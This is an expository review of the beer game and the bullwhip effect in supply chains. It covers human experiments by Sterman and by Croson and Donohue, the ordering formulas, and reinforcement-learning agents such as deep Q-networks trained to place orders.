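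The delay multiplies changes in the forecast, so orders swing more when the forecast is more volatile. Averaging over four weeks instead of ten raises the ratio to 5. The type of forecast also matters. Exponential smoothing moves the forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest demand each week. Chen and colleagues compare it with a moving average that has equally large forecast errors. At $L = 4$ and $p = 10$, their formula yields a ratio of 3.04 for exponential smoothing, largely because the latest week gets a weight of 18 per cent instead of 10. Forecasting a trend adds still more variance, even if demand has no trend, because the stage must estimate one more quantity from noisy data.

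Averaging demand over more weeks reduces the amplification, which disappears as the window grows, but it also makes the forecast slower to reflect a real change. After demand in the classic game rises from 4 to 8, a ten-week average takes ten weeks to catch up, and a 50-week average would still not have caught up when the game ended.

Shorter delays avoid this trade-off. If orders reached suppliers immediately, the lead time would fall to two weeks and the single-stage ratio to 1.48. Even if no sales figures were sent upstream with the orders, the exact ratio at the factory would be 6.3, below the 9.3 that comes from sending them without shortening the delay.

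Long delays can amplify order swings enormously. In Arief's simulation of a four-stage semiconductor chain, the chip foundry alone multiplies order variance by about ten, and the whole chain multiplies it by 427. But such amplification depends heavily on the demand series. Under the same ordering policy, it differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real semiconductor sales.

### What shared information leaves in place

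Sharing demand data stops each stage from mistaking its customer's forecast revisions for real demand, but the stages still revise their own forecasts. Chen and colleagues therefore find amplification even when all the stages share their data, forecasting method and ordering policy. Lee and colleagues note that firms with the same data may forecast differently, and suggest letting one member of the chain forecast and order for everyone. Knowing the demand distribution would help more, because players could then keep fixed targets.

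*Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) reviews work showing that a buyer who shares its projected orders can give the supplier much of the value of demand data. The supplier's costs then come from uncertainty about how the buyer will revise those projections. Orders that swing widely but predictably may be easier to supply than steadier orders that change without warning. A variance ratio does not separate predictable changes from unpredictable ones, which is one reason to be careful about treating it as a measure of cost.

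### Could rational players produce the beer game's swings?

Sterman attributed the swings in his games to misperceptions, above all players' neglect of beer they had already ordered. Lee and colleagues agree, from their own experience with the game, that this is part of the explanation. But they also offer the alternative hypothesis that players who don't know the demand pattern are right to treat a rise in orders as a signal.

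The order equation shows how much orders could swing under classic demand. Suppose every stage has a four-week lead time and a ten-week average, and demand has been 4 cases a week for long enough that every stage's average is 4. When demand rises to 8, the retailer orders 9.6 cases a week for ten weeks. It needs the 16 extra cases it orders over that time to fill its supply line at the higher rate of sales. But the wholesaler treats 9.6 as the new demand and orders 11.8, the distributor orders 15.0, and the factory orders 19.4. Ten weeks later, the factory's orders fall to 1.8.

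Factory orders in Sterman's games peaked higher, at an average of 32, but the same equation gives a peak of 68 when the forecast uses a four-week average. Players who forecast from only a few recent weeks could therefore produce swings as large as those in Sterman's games even if they accounted correctly for every case in their supply lines, so we can't tell from the size of the peak which explanation is right. A better test is to tell everyone the demand distribution, so that nobody has a reason to keep revising a forecast. When Croson and Donohue did this, orders still swung more upstream.

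## Why do human teams do so much worse than they could?

The average team in Sterman's games paid 2,028 dollars, even though the players had money at stake. That is about two and a half times the 792 dollars a team would have paid by copying every incoming order, which takes no thought. A team that switched to fixed targets in week 5 would have paid 204 dollars.

### What happened in Sterman's games

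Sterman gathered the records of 48 games over four years. The players kept the records by hand, and he threw out every game with more than minor bookkeeping errors. That left 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from MIT undergraduates to senior executives at a computer company. Games with larger swings and higher costs tended to contain more errors, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well people played.

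| Average of 11 games | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (dollars) | 383 | 635 | 630 | 380 |
| Benchmark cost (dollars) | 46 | 50 | 54 | 54 |
| Highest weekly order | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Variance of orders | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Lowest inventory level | −25 | −46 | −45 | −23 |
| Highest inventory level | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |

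Customer demand rose once, in week 5, and then stayed constant. Stock ran down at the retailer first and then at each stage up the chain, and the players responded by ordering more. The deepest backlogs averaged 35 cases and came between weeks 20 and 25. When the ordered beer arrived, stock rose to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30, and orders fell. A full cycle took about 21 weeks.

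After each session, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had been ordering. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell to 12 or fewer. They blamed this imaginary wave for their losses, and few suggested that their own orders were the cause. Some could not believe the real customer orders.

### The Sterman formula

Sterman proposed that players start from what they expect their customer to order and then adjust for stock. For a stage with inventory level $I(t)$ and supply line $SL(t)$, his formula is

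$$O(t) = \max\bigl\{0,\; \hat{D}(t) + \alpha\,[\,S' - I(t) - \beta\,SL(t)\,]\bigr\},$$

$$\hat{D}(t) = \theta\,D(t-1) + (1-\theta)\,\hat{D}(t-1).$$

- $\hat{D}(t)$ is expected demand. Each week it moves a fraction $\theta$ of the way towards the latest incoming order.
- $S'$ is the player's target for stock plus whatever part of the supply line the player counts.
- $\alpha$ is the fraction of the gap below that target that the player orders each week.
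- $\beta$ is the fraction of the supply line that the player counts. At 1 the player counts every case on order, and at 0 the player forgets an order until it arrives.

The 204-dollar benchmark comes from the same formula. Sterman searched for the settings with the lowest total cost and found $\theta = 0$, $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $S' = 28$ (20 for the factory). With these settings, expected demand stays at its initial value of 4, and the order is $32 - [I(t) + SL(t)]$, or $24 - [I(t) + SL(t)]$ for the factory. This is the base-stock policy with the targets for classic demand.

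Real players were far from those settings. On average $\alpha$ was 0.26, $\beta$ was 0.34 and $S'$ was 17. Only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds of their supply line. Sterman roughly estimated that players wanted about 14 cases in stock and 8 on order. The 14 is close to the 12 they started with, and the 8 is half of what a stage needs on order even when customers buy only 4 cases a week.

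When its settings were fitted to each player, the formula accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variance in orders. That fit is close enough that researchers such as Paine use the formula to simulate human teammates when they train learning agents.

### Ordering the same beer twice

Suppose a stage sells 4 cases a week, has a four-week lead time and always gets its deliveries on time. Its stock is 12 cases below the player's target. The player orders half the gap each week ($\alpha = 0.5$) and ignores everything on order ($\beta = 0$).

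At the end of week 1 the stage is 12 cases short, and the player orders 10 cases, 4 to cover sales and 6 to reduce the gap. That beer won't arrive until week 5. The stage is still 12 cases short in weeks 2, 3 and 4, so the player orders 10 each week. In week 5 the first 6 extra cases arrive and halve the gap, and the player orders 7. The player has now ordered 27 extra cases to fill a gap of 12. By week 9 the stage has 15 cases too many and the player has stopped ordering. By week 17 it is 10 cases short and the cycle repeats, although customers have bought 4 cases a week throughout. A player who counted the supply line would have ordered 12 extra cases in total and then stopped.

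Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come yet.

The factory player on the Grizzly team did almost exactly this, with an $\alpha$ of 0.65 and a $\beta$ of zero. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week in weeks 18 and 19. Its stock later reached 69 cases, while its distributor's orders fell to about 5 a week. The factory player on the Suds team had a more erratic customer, whose orders also peaked at 50. But this player counted the whole supply line and corrected about a third of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung less than the distributor's.

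A player who deliberately keeps more on order because sales have risen can also have a low fitted $\beta$, just like one who has lost track of the supply line. For example, a sensible player might want 12 cases in stock and order enough to keep them there. This player has 16 cases on order when customers buy 4 a week and 32 when they buy 8. Stock is the same in both situations and orders match demand in both, so with a single fixed $S'$, the formula can match both only if $\beta$ is zero (or if the player never corrects gaps at all). The two kinds of player are easier to tell apart in games where players know the demand distribution.

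### When everyone knows the demand distribution

Croson and Donohue told all their players that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout the game. The announcement removed the last of the four rational causes of amplification. Eleven teams of business students played for 48 weeks at separate computers, for a bonus of up to 20 dollars each.

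If the players had used fixed targets, every stage's orders would have varied about as much as customer demand. Instead, the variance of orders rose at 27 of the 33 links between neighbouring stages. Factory orders had 5.4 times the variance of retail orders, compared with 5.5 times in Sterman's games. The demand patterns differ, so the comparison is rough, but knowing the demand distribution seems to have helped the players very little.

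Croson and Donohue also estimated how players adjusted their orders for beer in stock and beer already on order, without assuming that anyone was forecasting. An extra case in stock reduced a player's next order by 0.24 cases on average, and an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Under a base-stock policy, both reductions would be one case. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock.

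Another eleven teams played the same game with a bar chart on their screens that showed all four inventory levels every week.

| Average variance of orders | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players see their own stock | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Players see everyone's stock | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |

Customer demand has a variance of 6.7. Croson and Donohue use 5.3, which would be right if customers could buy fractions of a case. At the factory, the chart removed about 42 per cent of the variance above 6.7. Orders still became more variable at 23 of the 33 links, and 42 of the 44 players still gave less weight to beer on order.

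Nearly all the improvement was upstream. Croson and Donohue think that distributors and factories used the chart to anticipate a downstream shortage before the orders reached them. Retailers could see that their suppliers were running out, but this information hardly changed how they ordered. A company with a limited budget might therefore do better to send stock figures up the chain than down it.

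The evidence that sharing stock figures helps is not very strong. Croson and Donohue report a p-value of 0.028 for the drop in order variance, but this is one-sided, and the two-sided value is 0.056. The test also treats four teammates as independent observations, although each player's orders affect the others'. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, describe a repeat of the experiment with 484 students at two universities. The median variance fell at both, from 30.9 to 19.8 at Wisconsin-Madison (p = 0.048) and from 20.5 to 17.6 at Texas-Dallas (p = 0.221). They call this a partial replication. Some players' orders had variances thousands of times larger than the median, which had not happened in the original study.

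### When demand never changes

Players upstream of the retailer in Croson and Donohue's game still had to guess what would arrive each week. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) removed the uncertainty about customers by setting demand at 4 cases every week. The experimenters announced this, displayed it on every screen and quizzed the players on it, and everyone answered correctly. Each stage started with no stock, no backlog and 4 cases at every step of the pipeline. A team that ordered 4 cases a week would have paid nothing for 48 weeks.

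None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Excluding two extreme teams, the median cost was $9,151, and factory orders peaked at an average of 215 cases in a single week.

Afterwards, several players wrote that they knew ordering 4 was best but did not believe their teammates knew it or would do it. Croson and colleagues call this coordination risk, which arises when a result depends on several people's decisions and nobody can be sure what rule the others are following. A nervous player wants a few spare cases as protection, but when nobody has stock, the only way to get them is to order more than 4, which immediately puts the supplier into backlog. The supplier sees a jump in orders that demand cannot explain, concludes that teammates really are unpredictable, and orders extra too. One factory player complained of teammates whose orders went from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

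Three more experiments, each with 40 players, tested this idea. The table leaves out the extreme teams.

| Experiment | Median standard deviation of orders | Median team cost (dollars) | Median $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant demand, no starting stock | 15.7 | 9,151 | 0.08 |
| Same, with the best rule announced to all | 5.4 | 3,396 | 0.10 |
| Same, with the rule announced and three programmed teammates | 1.7 (one human) | – | 0.14 |
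| Constant demand, 12 cases of starting stock | 3.8 | 1,890 | 0.24 |

The announced rule was to keep stock plus outstanding orders at 16 cases, or 12 for the factory. With the announcement, the swings shrank by about two thirds, although orders still became more variable from stage to stage. In the experiment with programmed teammates, each person played with three computer players and knew that all three would follow the best rule. These people received steady orders, so the fairest comparison is with retailers in the all-human games, who did too. The median standard deviation of retailers' orders was 3.9 without the announcement and 2.5 with it. For people with programmed teammates it was 1.7, a further drop that could easily be chance.

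Starting every stage with 12 cases cut the median team's costs by about four fifths, more than announcing the rule did. In theory the team didn't need this stock, because demand was certain. If every player had ordered 4 cases a week, holding it would have cost the team 24 dollars a week, or 1,152 dollars over the game. Croson and colleagues call this extra inventory coordination stock. It lets a stage absorb a strange order without running out, though it doesn't make teammates any more reliable. It might not be worth the expense where holding a case costs more than owing one.

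### Misjudgment, mistrust or panic?

Neglect of the supply line is the best-supported explanation. It appeared in every one of these experiments. Even players who had just heard the best rule explained, and had been explicitly told to count outstanding orders, gave those orders about a tenth of their proper weight. The neglect persisted when teammates were programmed. Croson and colleagues also point to one-person stock-control tasks where people make the same mistake with no teammate to distrust.

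The falling swings are weaker evidence of mistrust than they seem, because announcing the rule both taught each player what to do and assured each player that the others knew it too. A cleaner test, which Croson and colleagues did not run, would give the rule privately to each player on some teams, so that players knew it but could not be sure that their teammates did.

In the first experiment, 72 per cent of players departed from orders of 4 before anything had gone wrong. When players were told that their teammates were programmed to play correctly, 69 per cent still did, and their first departures were no smaller on average. Perhaps they distrusted the announcement, or perhaps having no stock made them uneasy.

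The improvement may instead come from calmer reactions to shortages. The median player ordered 47 per cent of any gap each week in the first experiment and between 24 and 28 per cent in the other three. None of these differences is significant at the 5 per cent level, but a simulation by Croson and colleagues suggests that a change of this size matters. When all four simulated players had the first experiment's median settings, the factory's first peak was 16 cases and the team's cost was 1,650 dollars. Cutting $\alpha$, the fraction of the gap ordered each week, from 0.47 to 0.28 reduced the peak to 10 cases and the cost to 1,332 dollars.

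But 1,650 dollars is less than a fifth of what the median human team paid, and a peak of 16 is far below 215. So ordinary misjudgment in every seat doesn't fully explain the real results. Part of the difference is that people vary, and one aggressive player can upset a whole chain, but panic seems to explain another part.

In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) distinguish hoarding, where people build up safety stock, from phantom ordering, where they order more than they need to meet demand. Both can make sense when buyers compete for scarce goods, but buyers in the beer game never do.

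For about four fifths of the players in the constant-demand experiments, the ordinary formula with a fixed target described their orders as well as a more elaborate one. The other fifth raised their targets when large orders came in or deliveries slowed. In the most extreme team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases a week, but the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000 and the distributor's 20,000. The fixed-target formula explains less than 5 per cent of the variation in those two players' orders, while a version in which targets rise with incoming orders and delivery times explains more than 70 per cent.

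The three explanations mostly account for different parts of the failure. Players' wish for spare stock, whether or not it comes from mistrust, can start the swings even when demand is steady. Players keep the swings going by neglecting the supply line, and the minority who panic produce the worst results. Of the three explanations, mistrust is the most likely to account for less of the failure in a better experiment.

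### Managers, training and practice

Logistics managers make similar mistakes to students. Croson and Donohue ran their known-demand game with 20 members of a logistics managers' association. They dropped one of the five teams, which finished last, because its distributor and factory had colluded. In the other four, orders became more variable at 9 of 12 links, and 15 of the 16 managers gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. Factory orders had about 2.3 times the variance of retail orders, compared with 5.4 times for students. But the managers had volunteered without pay and many already knew the game, so their better result may be due more to having played it than to their work experience.

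Training reduces the swings more than it corrects their cause. The announced rule, a short lesson in optimal play, made the swings smaller without making players count their outstanding orders. Sterman had already seen a reason to expect slow learning. Players who blame customers for the swings conclude that they need better forecasts, but better forecasts don't stop them from reordering beer that is already on order.

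Researchers disagree most about whether practice helps. In two beer-game experiments by Fu and Gonzalez, repeated play improved performance significantly, which they present as contrary to earlier findings. Croson and colleagues doubt that experience alone can eliminate the bullwhip effect. These positions are compatible, since a player can improve a great deal and still amplify orders. Croson and colleagues also suggest that experience could make matters worse, because managers who have lived through a shortage may decide that their partners are unreliable and start ordering extra sooner.

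## What makes the game hard for learning agents?

A learning agent must work out from costs alone which of its past orders were mistakes. Those costs arrive weeks after the orders and also depend on three other players whose stock the agent cannot see. The agent has no reason to forget beer it has already ordered, as a human player might, because a simulator can report the supply line to it every week.

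### The game as a formal model

Researchers state the problem exactly by writing it as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the current actions fix the odds of every possible next state, so nothing earlier matters. "Partially observable" means that agents see only part of the state, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on what it alone has seen. Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems*, set out the model for supply chains in general. In the beer game it has these parts:

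- The agents are the four stages, $i = 1$ to $4$.
- The state $s(t)$ is everything on the board. When players are about to write their orders, fifteen numbers describe it: four inventory levels, three order slips on their way upstream, six shipments on their way downstream and two batches of beer in the factory. Classic demand adds the week number.
- The action $a_i(t)$ is the order that stage $i$ places, which can be any whole number from zero upwards.
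- The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each possible state next week. It consists of the game's equations for shipments, stock and delays, and customer demand is the only source of chance in it.
- The observation $o_i(t)$ is the stage's own local information for the week, such as its stock and supply line.
- The reward $r(t)$ is the team's cost for the week with a minus sign, and all four agents receive the same one.
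- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

A solution is a set of four policies, each of which chooses $a_i(t)$ from that stage's own observations $o_i(1), \dots, o_i(t)$. Together they should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(t)\right].$$

Of the fifteen numbers, the retailer sees its own inventory level and remembers the slip it wrote last week. From its supply line, it also knows the total amount of beer in the two shipping boxes or still owed by the wholesaler, but not how that total is divided. It has to guess the rest from what has happened so far, so its policy needs the whole history, not just this week's observation.

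### What the complexity result means for four players

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues note that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, a result they credit to Bernstein and colleagues (2002). NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no method can solve all of them in polynomial time.

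The number of possible policies indicates how difficult the game is. Suppose each player could see only whether it had stock or a backlog, and could order only 4 or 8 cases. In a three-week game, a player might face 2 histories in the first week, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. A policy picks an order for each of these 14 histories, so there are $2^{14}$, or 16,384, possible policies for one player and about 72 quadrillion for the team of four. In a five-week game, the team would have $2^{248}$ possible policies.

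But the theorem describes how the worst-case computation grows across a whole family of problems, and it doesn't show that the beer game is among the hardest of them. When only the retailer pays for backlog, the game is still a Dec-POMDP, yet Clark and Scarf's method finds the best targets one stage at a time. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding a good policy for one particular game with four players and fixed settings.

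The worst-case complexity of Dec-POMDPs rules out an efficient solver that would handle all of them, including the beer game. Researchers must either exploit the structure of a particular problem or search without a guarantee of finding the best policy. *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025) takes a middle course for retailers who share information about stock. It rewrites their joint problem as one for a single coordinator, then applies an established single-agent planning method.

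### An order and its consequences

Beer arrives four weeks after the retailer orders it if the wholesaler has stock. If every stage has run out, the order takes six weeks to reach the factory, the factory brews for three weeks, and the beer takes another six to come down. The retailer then waits 15 weeks in a game that lasts about 36. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues treat this as the worst case, but the wait can be longer if a supplier has stopped ordering.

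An agent that discounts later rewards by 10 per cent a week gives a cost fifteen weeks away about a fifth of the weight of an immediate one.

Even when the consequence arrives, the agent can't tell which order caused it. Suppose the wholesaler always delivers on time and the retailer is 4 cases short in week 20. The retailer's inventory level that week depends on the sum of all its orders from week 1 to week 16, so ordering 4 more cases in any one of those weeks would have prevented the shortage. Similarly, one extra case ordered in week 5 raises the inventory level in week 9 and every week after that until the retailer orders a case less. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A shared reward makes it harder, because the week's cost also depends on what the other three players have done.

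### Teammates who are also learning

An agent can treat teammates with fixed rules as part of the environment, because even if they play badly, what it learns about them in one episode remains true in the next.

When teammates also learn, an agent's best policy keeps changing. Early in training, for example, the wholesaler might order almost at random and run out so often that the retailer's deliveries take six weeks. With sales of 8 cases a week, the retailer learns to keep its inventory position at about 48 cases. Then the wholesaler improves and delivers in four weeks. The retailer now has 16 cases too many, which cost 8 dollars a week, so it starts to order less. This makes the wholesaler's policy out of date too, because it learned to serve a retailer that ordered more.

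This is called non-stationarity. Mousa and colleagues warn that it can leave agents with poor policies when each one learns only from its own observations and actions. Training with information from the whole chain makes the environment look steadier to each agent.

### No upper limit on orders

Q-learning, the method behind much of the work on the game, estimates how much future reward will follow from each action in each state. The estimate is called a Q-value. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, the agent moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a new one:

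$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr].$$

In the simplest version of Q-learning, the agent keeps the Q-values in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. It must try every pair many times to learn the best policy. The beer game sets no limit on orders, backlog or stock, so the full table would be infinite.

A single exploratory order can also affect most of an episode. An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn about them, but in the beer game it can't cancel an order. If it orders 200 cases when customers buy 8 a week, the beer takes 25 weeks to sell, and the agent spends most of the episode learning about a situation that good play would never produce.

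### Adding a memory and narrowing the choice

Designers usually handle hidden information and delayed consequences by giving the agent its recent history as well as the current week's observation. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues feed their network five numbers for each of the last 5 or 10 weeks. They say the window should ideally cover the 15 or 16 weeks that an order might take, but a network with a larger input takes longer to train. *Online Supplements for A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* reports lower costs with the 10-week window, although some agents with the 5-week window also did well.

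Mousa and colleagues found that much less history was enough. They trained agents in a four-stage chain with different sets of inputs and retuned the training settings for each set. The best agents used demand from only one previous week. Adding a recurrent layer, which lets a network carry a memory from week to week, improved results little or not at all, lengthened training and made the results more variable.

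The two findings probably differ because the agents observe different information. In the chain that Mousa and colleagues simulate, orders reach suppliers without delay, and the best agents also observe the size and arrival time of each incoming shipment, so a history adds less information.

The d+x rule solves the problem of unlimited order sizes. The agent orders $d + x$, where $d$ is the order it has just received and $x$ is an adjustment from a short list. For classic demand, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues let $x$ be any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives the agent 17 choices a week.

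The rule builds in some knowledge of good play. Under a base-stock policy, $x$ is 0 once a stage has reached its target, so the agent only has to learn when to order more or less than the order it received.

An agent that can adjust the incoming order only within fixed limits can't ignore a customer who panics. If a panicked wholesaler orders 50 cases, a distributor with a lower limit of −8 must order at least 42, even if its warehouse is full. An agent rarely needs a large negative adjustment to play well with steady teammates, but it might with human-like ones.

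### Why selfish agents learn to order nothing

A shared reward prevents the failure mentioned earlier, in which upstream agents that pay nothing for backlog and minimise their own costs never order. The wholesaler's cost in that case is

$$C_2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h\,H_2(t).$$

Ordering more can never reduce $H_2$, the wholesaler's stock, so ordering nothing is at least as good for the wholesaler as any other policy, whatever its teammates do. The same is true for the distributor and the factory.

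Suppose that, with classic demand and the standard starting position and costs, the retailer keeps to its target of 32 and the other three order nothing from week 1. The wholesaler still receives the 16 cases it had on order, and it ships its last beer in week 6. The retailer runs out of stock in week 8. From week 9 customers get nothing, and by week 36 the retailer owes them 224 cases. Throughout those weeks the distributor has 20 cases and the factory has 16, because nobody has ordered them.

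| Cost over 36 weeks (dollars) | Upstream stages order nothing | All four keep fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 3,284 | 36 |
| Wholesaler | 22 | 44 |
| Distributor | 350 | 52 |
| Factory | 284 | 48 |
| Team | 3,940 | 180 |

Only the wholesaler gains, saving 22 dollars. The distributor and the factory do far worse than they would in a cooperative team, but neither can improve its result by ordering beer, because that would add to the stock it can't sell.

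A well-trained agent has therefore learned to do what this reward asks of it, so the reward has to change because more training would not help. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues add a correction based on the team's cost after each training game, while Mousa and colleagues give every agent the average profit of all the stages. Both changes tie each agent's reward to how well the retailer's customers are served, but they also bring back the credit assignment problem, because a teammate's mistake lowers the reward for a good order.

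### The first learned policies

Early researchers avoided most of these difficulties by making the problem smaller. In *Computers Play the Beer Game*, Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong (2002) used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidate rules, favours the better ones, recombines them and makes small random changes. In *Inventory Management in Supply Chains*, Giannoccaro and Pontrandolfo (2002) used reinforcement learning to look for a single ordering policy for a whole three-stage chain. Chaharsooghi, Heydari and Zegordi (2008) extended that approach to the four stages of the beer game.

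| Study | What the policy reads | What it can order | Size of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbrough and colleagues | Each stage's own incoming order | That order plus a constant between −31 and 31 | About 16.8 million team rules |
| Giannoccaro and Pontrandolfo | Inventory positions of all three stages, in 10 intervals each | 0 to 30 cases at each stage | 1,000 states, 29,791 combinations of orders |
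| Chaharsooghi and colleagues | Inventory positions of all four stages, in 9 intervals each | Incoming order plus 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 6,561 states, 256 combinations of orders |

Kimbrough and colleagues coded each stage's constant as six binary digits, one for the sign and five for the size. A team rule joins the codes for all four stages, and its score is the team's total cost over 35 weeks. Under classic demand, the search settled on a constant of zero for every stage within four generations. These agents had far lower costs than the groups of MBA students and undergraduates they were compared with.

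On the standard board, a team that orders to meet fixed stock targets has only about a quarter of the costs of a team that passes orders on unchanged, which Kimbrough and colleagues call the optimal policy for this game. Passing orders on may be the best of the rules they searched, which add a constant to each incoming order. Those rules ignore stock, so the search could not have found the fixed targets.

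They also report that the bullwhip effect disappeared in every test. When demand varied randomly between 0 and 15, the variance of orders was 26.1 at the retailer and 26.9 at the factory. But adding a constant to a series of orders doesn't change its variance, so the agents had no means of producing a large bullwhip effect, and almost any rule in this format would have passed that test.

When delivery times also varied at random, between 0 and 4 weeks, the best team added 1, 1, 2 and 1 cases a week to the orders they received, from retailer to factory. Its cost was 2,555, compared with 7,463 for passing orders on unchanged. The added cases slowly build safety stock, but they also make the factory order 5 cases a week more than customers buy, or about 175 over the game. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that stock would grow without limit if the game continued indefinitely, and that in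 the long run only some version of passing orders on can be optimal.

No agent in these experiments could lower its own cost by changing its rule while its teammates kept theirs. This is consistent with the order-nothing example because every stage pays for its backlog in the main version of the game.

A table of Q-values, unlike a constant, lets the adjustment depend on stock. On the problem with random delivery times, Chaharsooghi and colleagues' policy cost 2,417, about 5 per cent less than the genetic algorithm's. Fazel Zarandi, Anssari and colleagues list this result in *A Multi-Agent Model for Supply Chain Ordering Management*, along with three more tests that used the same demand and delivery-time distributions. The genetic algorithm's cost was 2 per cent lower in one of the three, and reinforcement learning's was about 3 per cent lower in the other two. The cost of passing orders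 on ranged from 5,453 to 8,397 in those three tests, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

Fazel Zarandi and colleagues claim to beat both methods with a genetic algorithm that gives each stage several constants to use at different times. They report a best cost of 1,979 on the first problem, but their figures can't all come from the same game. With one constant per stage, their best team ordered one extra case a week at the distributor and passed orders on at the other stages, for a cost of 2,124. That would be 5,339 less than passing orders on at all four stages. But one extra case a week adds up to at most 35 cases by the end. Even if each extra case reduced the backlog by one case at three stages, at their rate of 2 dollars per case per week, the saving would be under 3,800.

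Chaharsooghi and colleagues' list of adjustments includes no negative values of $x$, so a stage can't order less than its customer ordered, and its inventory position can't fall. An agent with too much stock can stop adding to it but can't reduce it. This may do little harm in a 35-week game that starts with too little stock.

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues point out a more basic limitation: both tabular studies give the policy every stage's inventory position in real time. The beer game forbids sharing this information, and doing so removes much of what makes the problem decentralised. Kimbrough and colleagues' ordering rules need no shared information during play, although the search that selects them scores the whole team. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues describe Kimbrough and colleagues' algorithm as receiving a snapshot of every agent, but each ordering rule responds only to the order its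 own stage has received.

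## Can one learning agent help a team that plays badly?

In simulations, a learning agent that takes over one stage of a badly run team can cut the team's costs by 4 to 81 per cent more than a base-stock player at the same stage would. The size of the gain depends largely on which stage the agent runs and who pays for backlog. These results come from the deep Q-network that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues described in 2017 and published in a journal in 2022. Unlike the earlier tabular policies, this agent uses only information available at its own stage. Fixed rules always run the other three stages, so the results don't show what four such agents would do together.

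### Replacing the table with a network

A deep Q-network estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. Similar states get similar Q-values, so the agent can estimate them reasonably well for a stock of 37 cases even if it has only held 36 or 38.

The network takes five inputs for each recent week: the stage's stock, backlog, supply line, incoming order and incoming shipment. A ten-week window therefore gives 50 inputs, which pass through three hidden layers of 180, 130 and 61 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. The final layer has one output for each adjustment $x$ that the d+x rule allows. With 17 possible adjustments, the network has about 42,000 weights to learn.

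Each week of training has four steps.

1. The agent chooses an adjustment. It picks one at random with a probability that falls from 90 to 10 per cent over the first four fifths of training. Otherwise it takes the one with the lowest Q-value, because the Q-values here estimate future costs.
2. It stores the state $s$, the adjustment $x$, the week's cost $c$ and the next state $s'$ in a replay memory, which keeps the latest million weeks.
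3. It draws 64 stored weeks at random and calculates a target $y$ for each.
4. It changes the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and $Q(s,x;\theta)$.

The target is the week's cost plus the lowest estimated cost from the next state onwards:

$$y = c + \min_{x'} Q(s', x'; \theta^-).$$

The agent trains on random draws from a replay memory because neighbouring weeks are similar. If it trained only on the current week, it would train only on shortages during a long shortage, and its estimates for other situations could get worse. Random draws from the memory mix shortages with gluts and quiet weeks.

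Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, called the target network. If the agent calculated $y$ with its current weights, every change to the network would also move the target. The agent therefore refreshes the copy only every 5,000 or 10,000 steps, and the longer interval generally gave steadier training. Both devices are standard in deep Q-networks, but *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and its Application in Supply Chain* (Oroojlooy, 2021) points out that no proof of convergence exists for non-linear estimators such as these.

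### Charging the agent for its teammates' costs

To keep upstream agents from learning to order nothing, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues change the stored costs after each training game. Let $c_i(t)$ be the cost of stage $i$ in week $t$, and $\bar{c}_j$ the average weekly cost of teammate $j$ over the whole game. The agent replaces each stored cost from that game with

$$c_i(t) + \frac{w}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} \bar{c}_j,$$

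where $w$ is a weight that the designers choose. If the three teammates averaged 6, 3 and 3 dollars a week and $w$ is 1, every week of the game becomes 4 dollars more expensive. The agent needs its teammates' costs only during training. Once trained, it plays on local information.

Over the game, the corrected costs add up to the agent's own total plus $w/3$ times its teammates' total. At $w = 3$, this is exactly the team's cost. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried larger weights, from 5 to 200, and *Online Supplements for A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* reports that 40 was best for a learning retailer. At that weight, a dollar of a teammate's cost counts as much as about 13 dollars of the retailer's own.

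The likely reason is that the correction is a weak signal. It adds the same amount to every week of a game, so the agent cannot tell which order raised costs and can only learn from differences between whole games. The correction can also be very small. When all four stages keep to the benchmark targets in the simplest version of the game, the retailer's three teammates have a combined cost of only 0.09 a week. A weight of 3 would add that amount to each week's cost, while a weight of 40 would add about 1.24. Agents further upstream, whose own costs are small, did better with lower weights.

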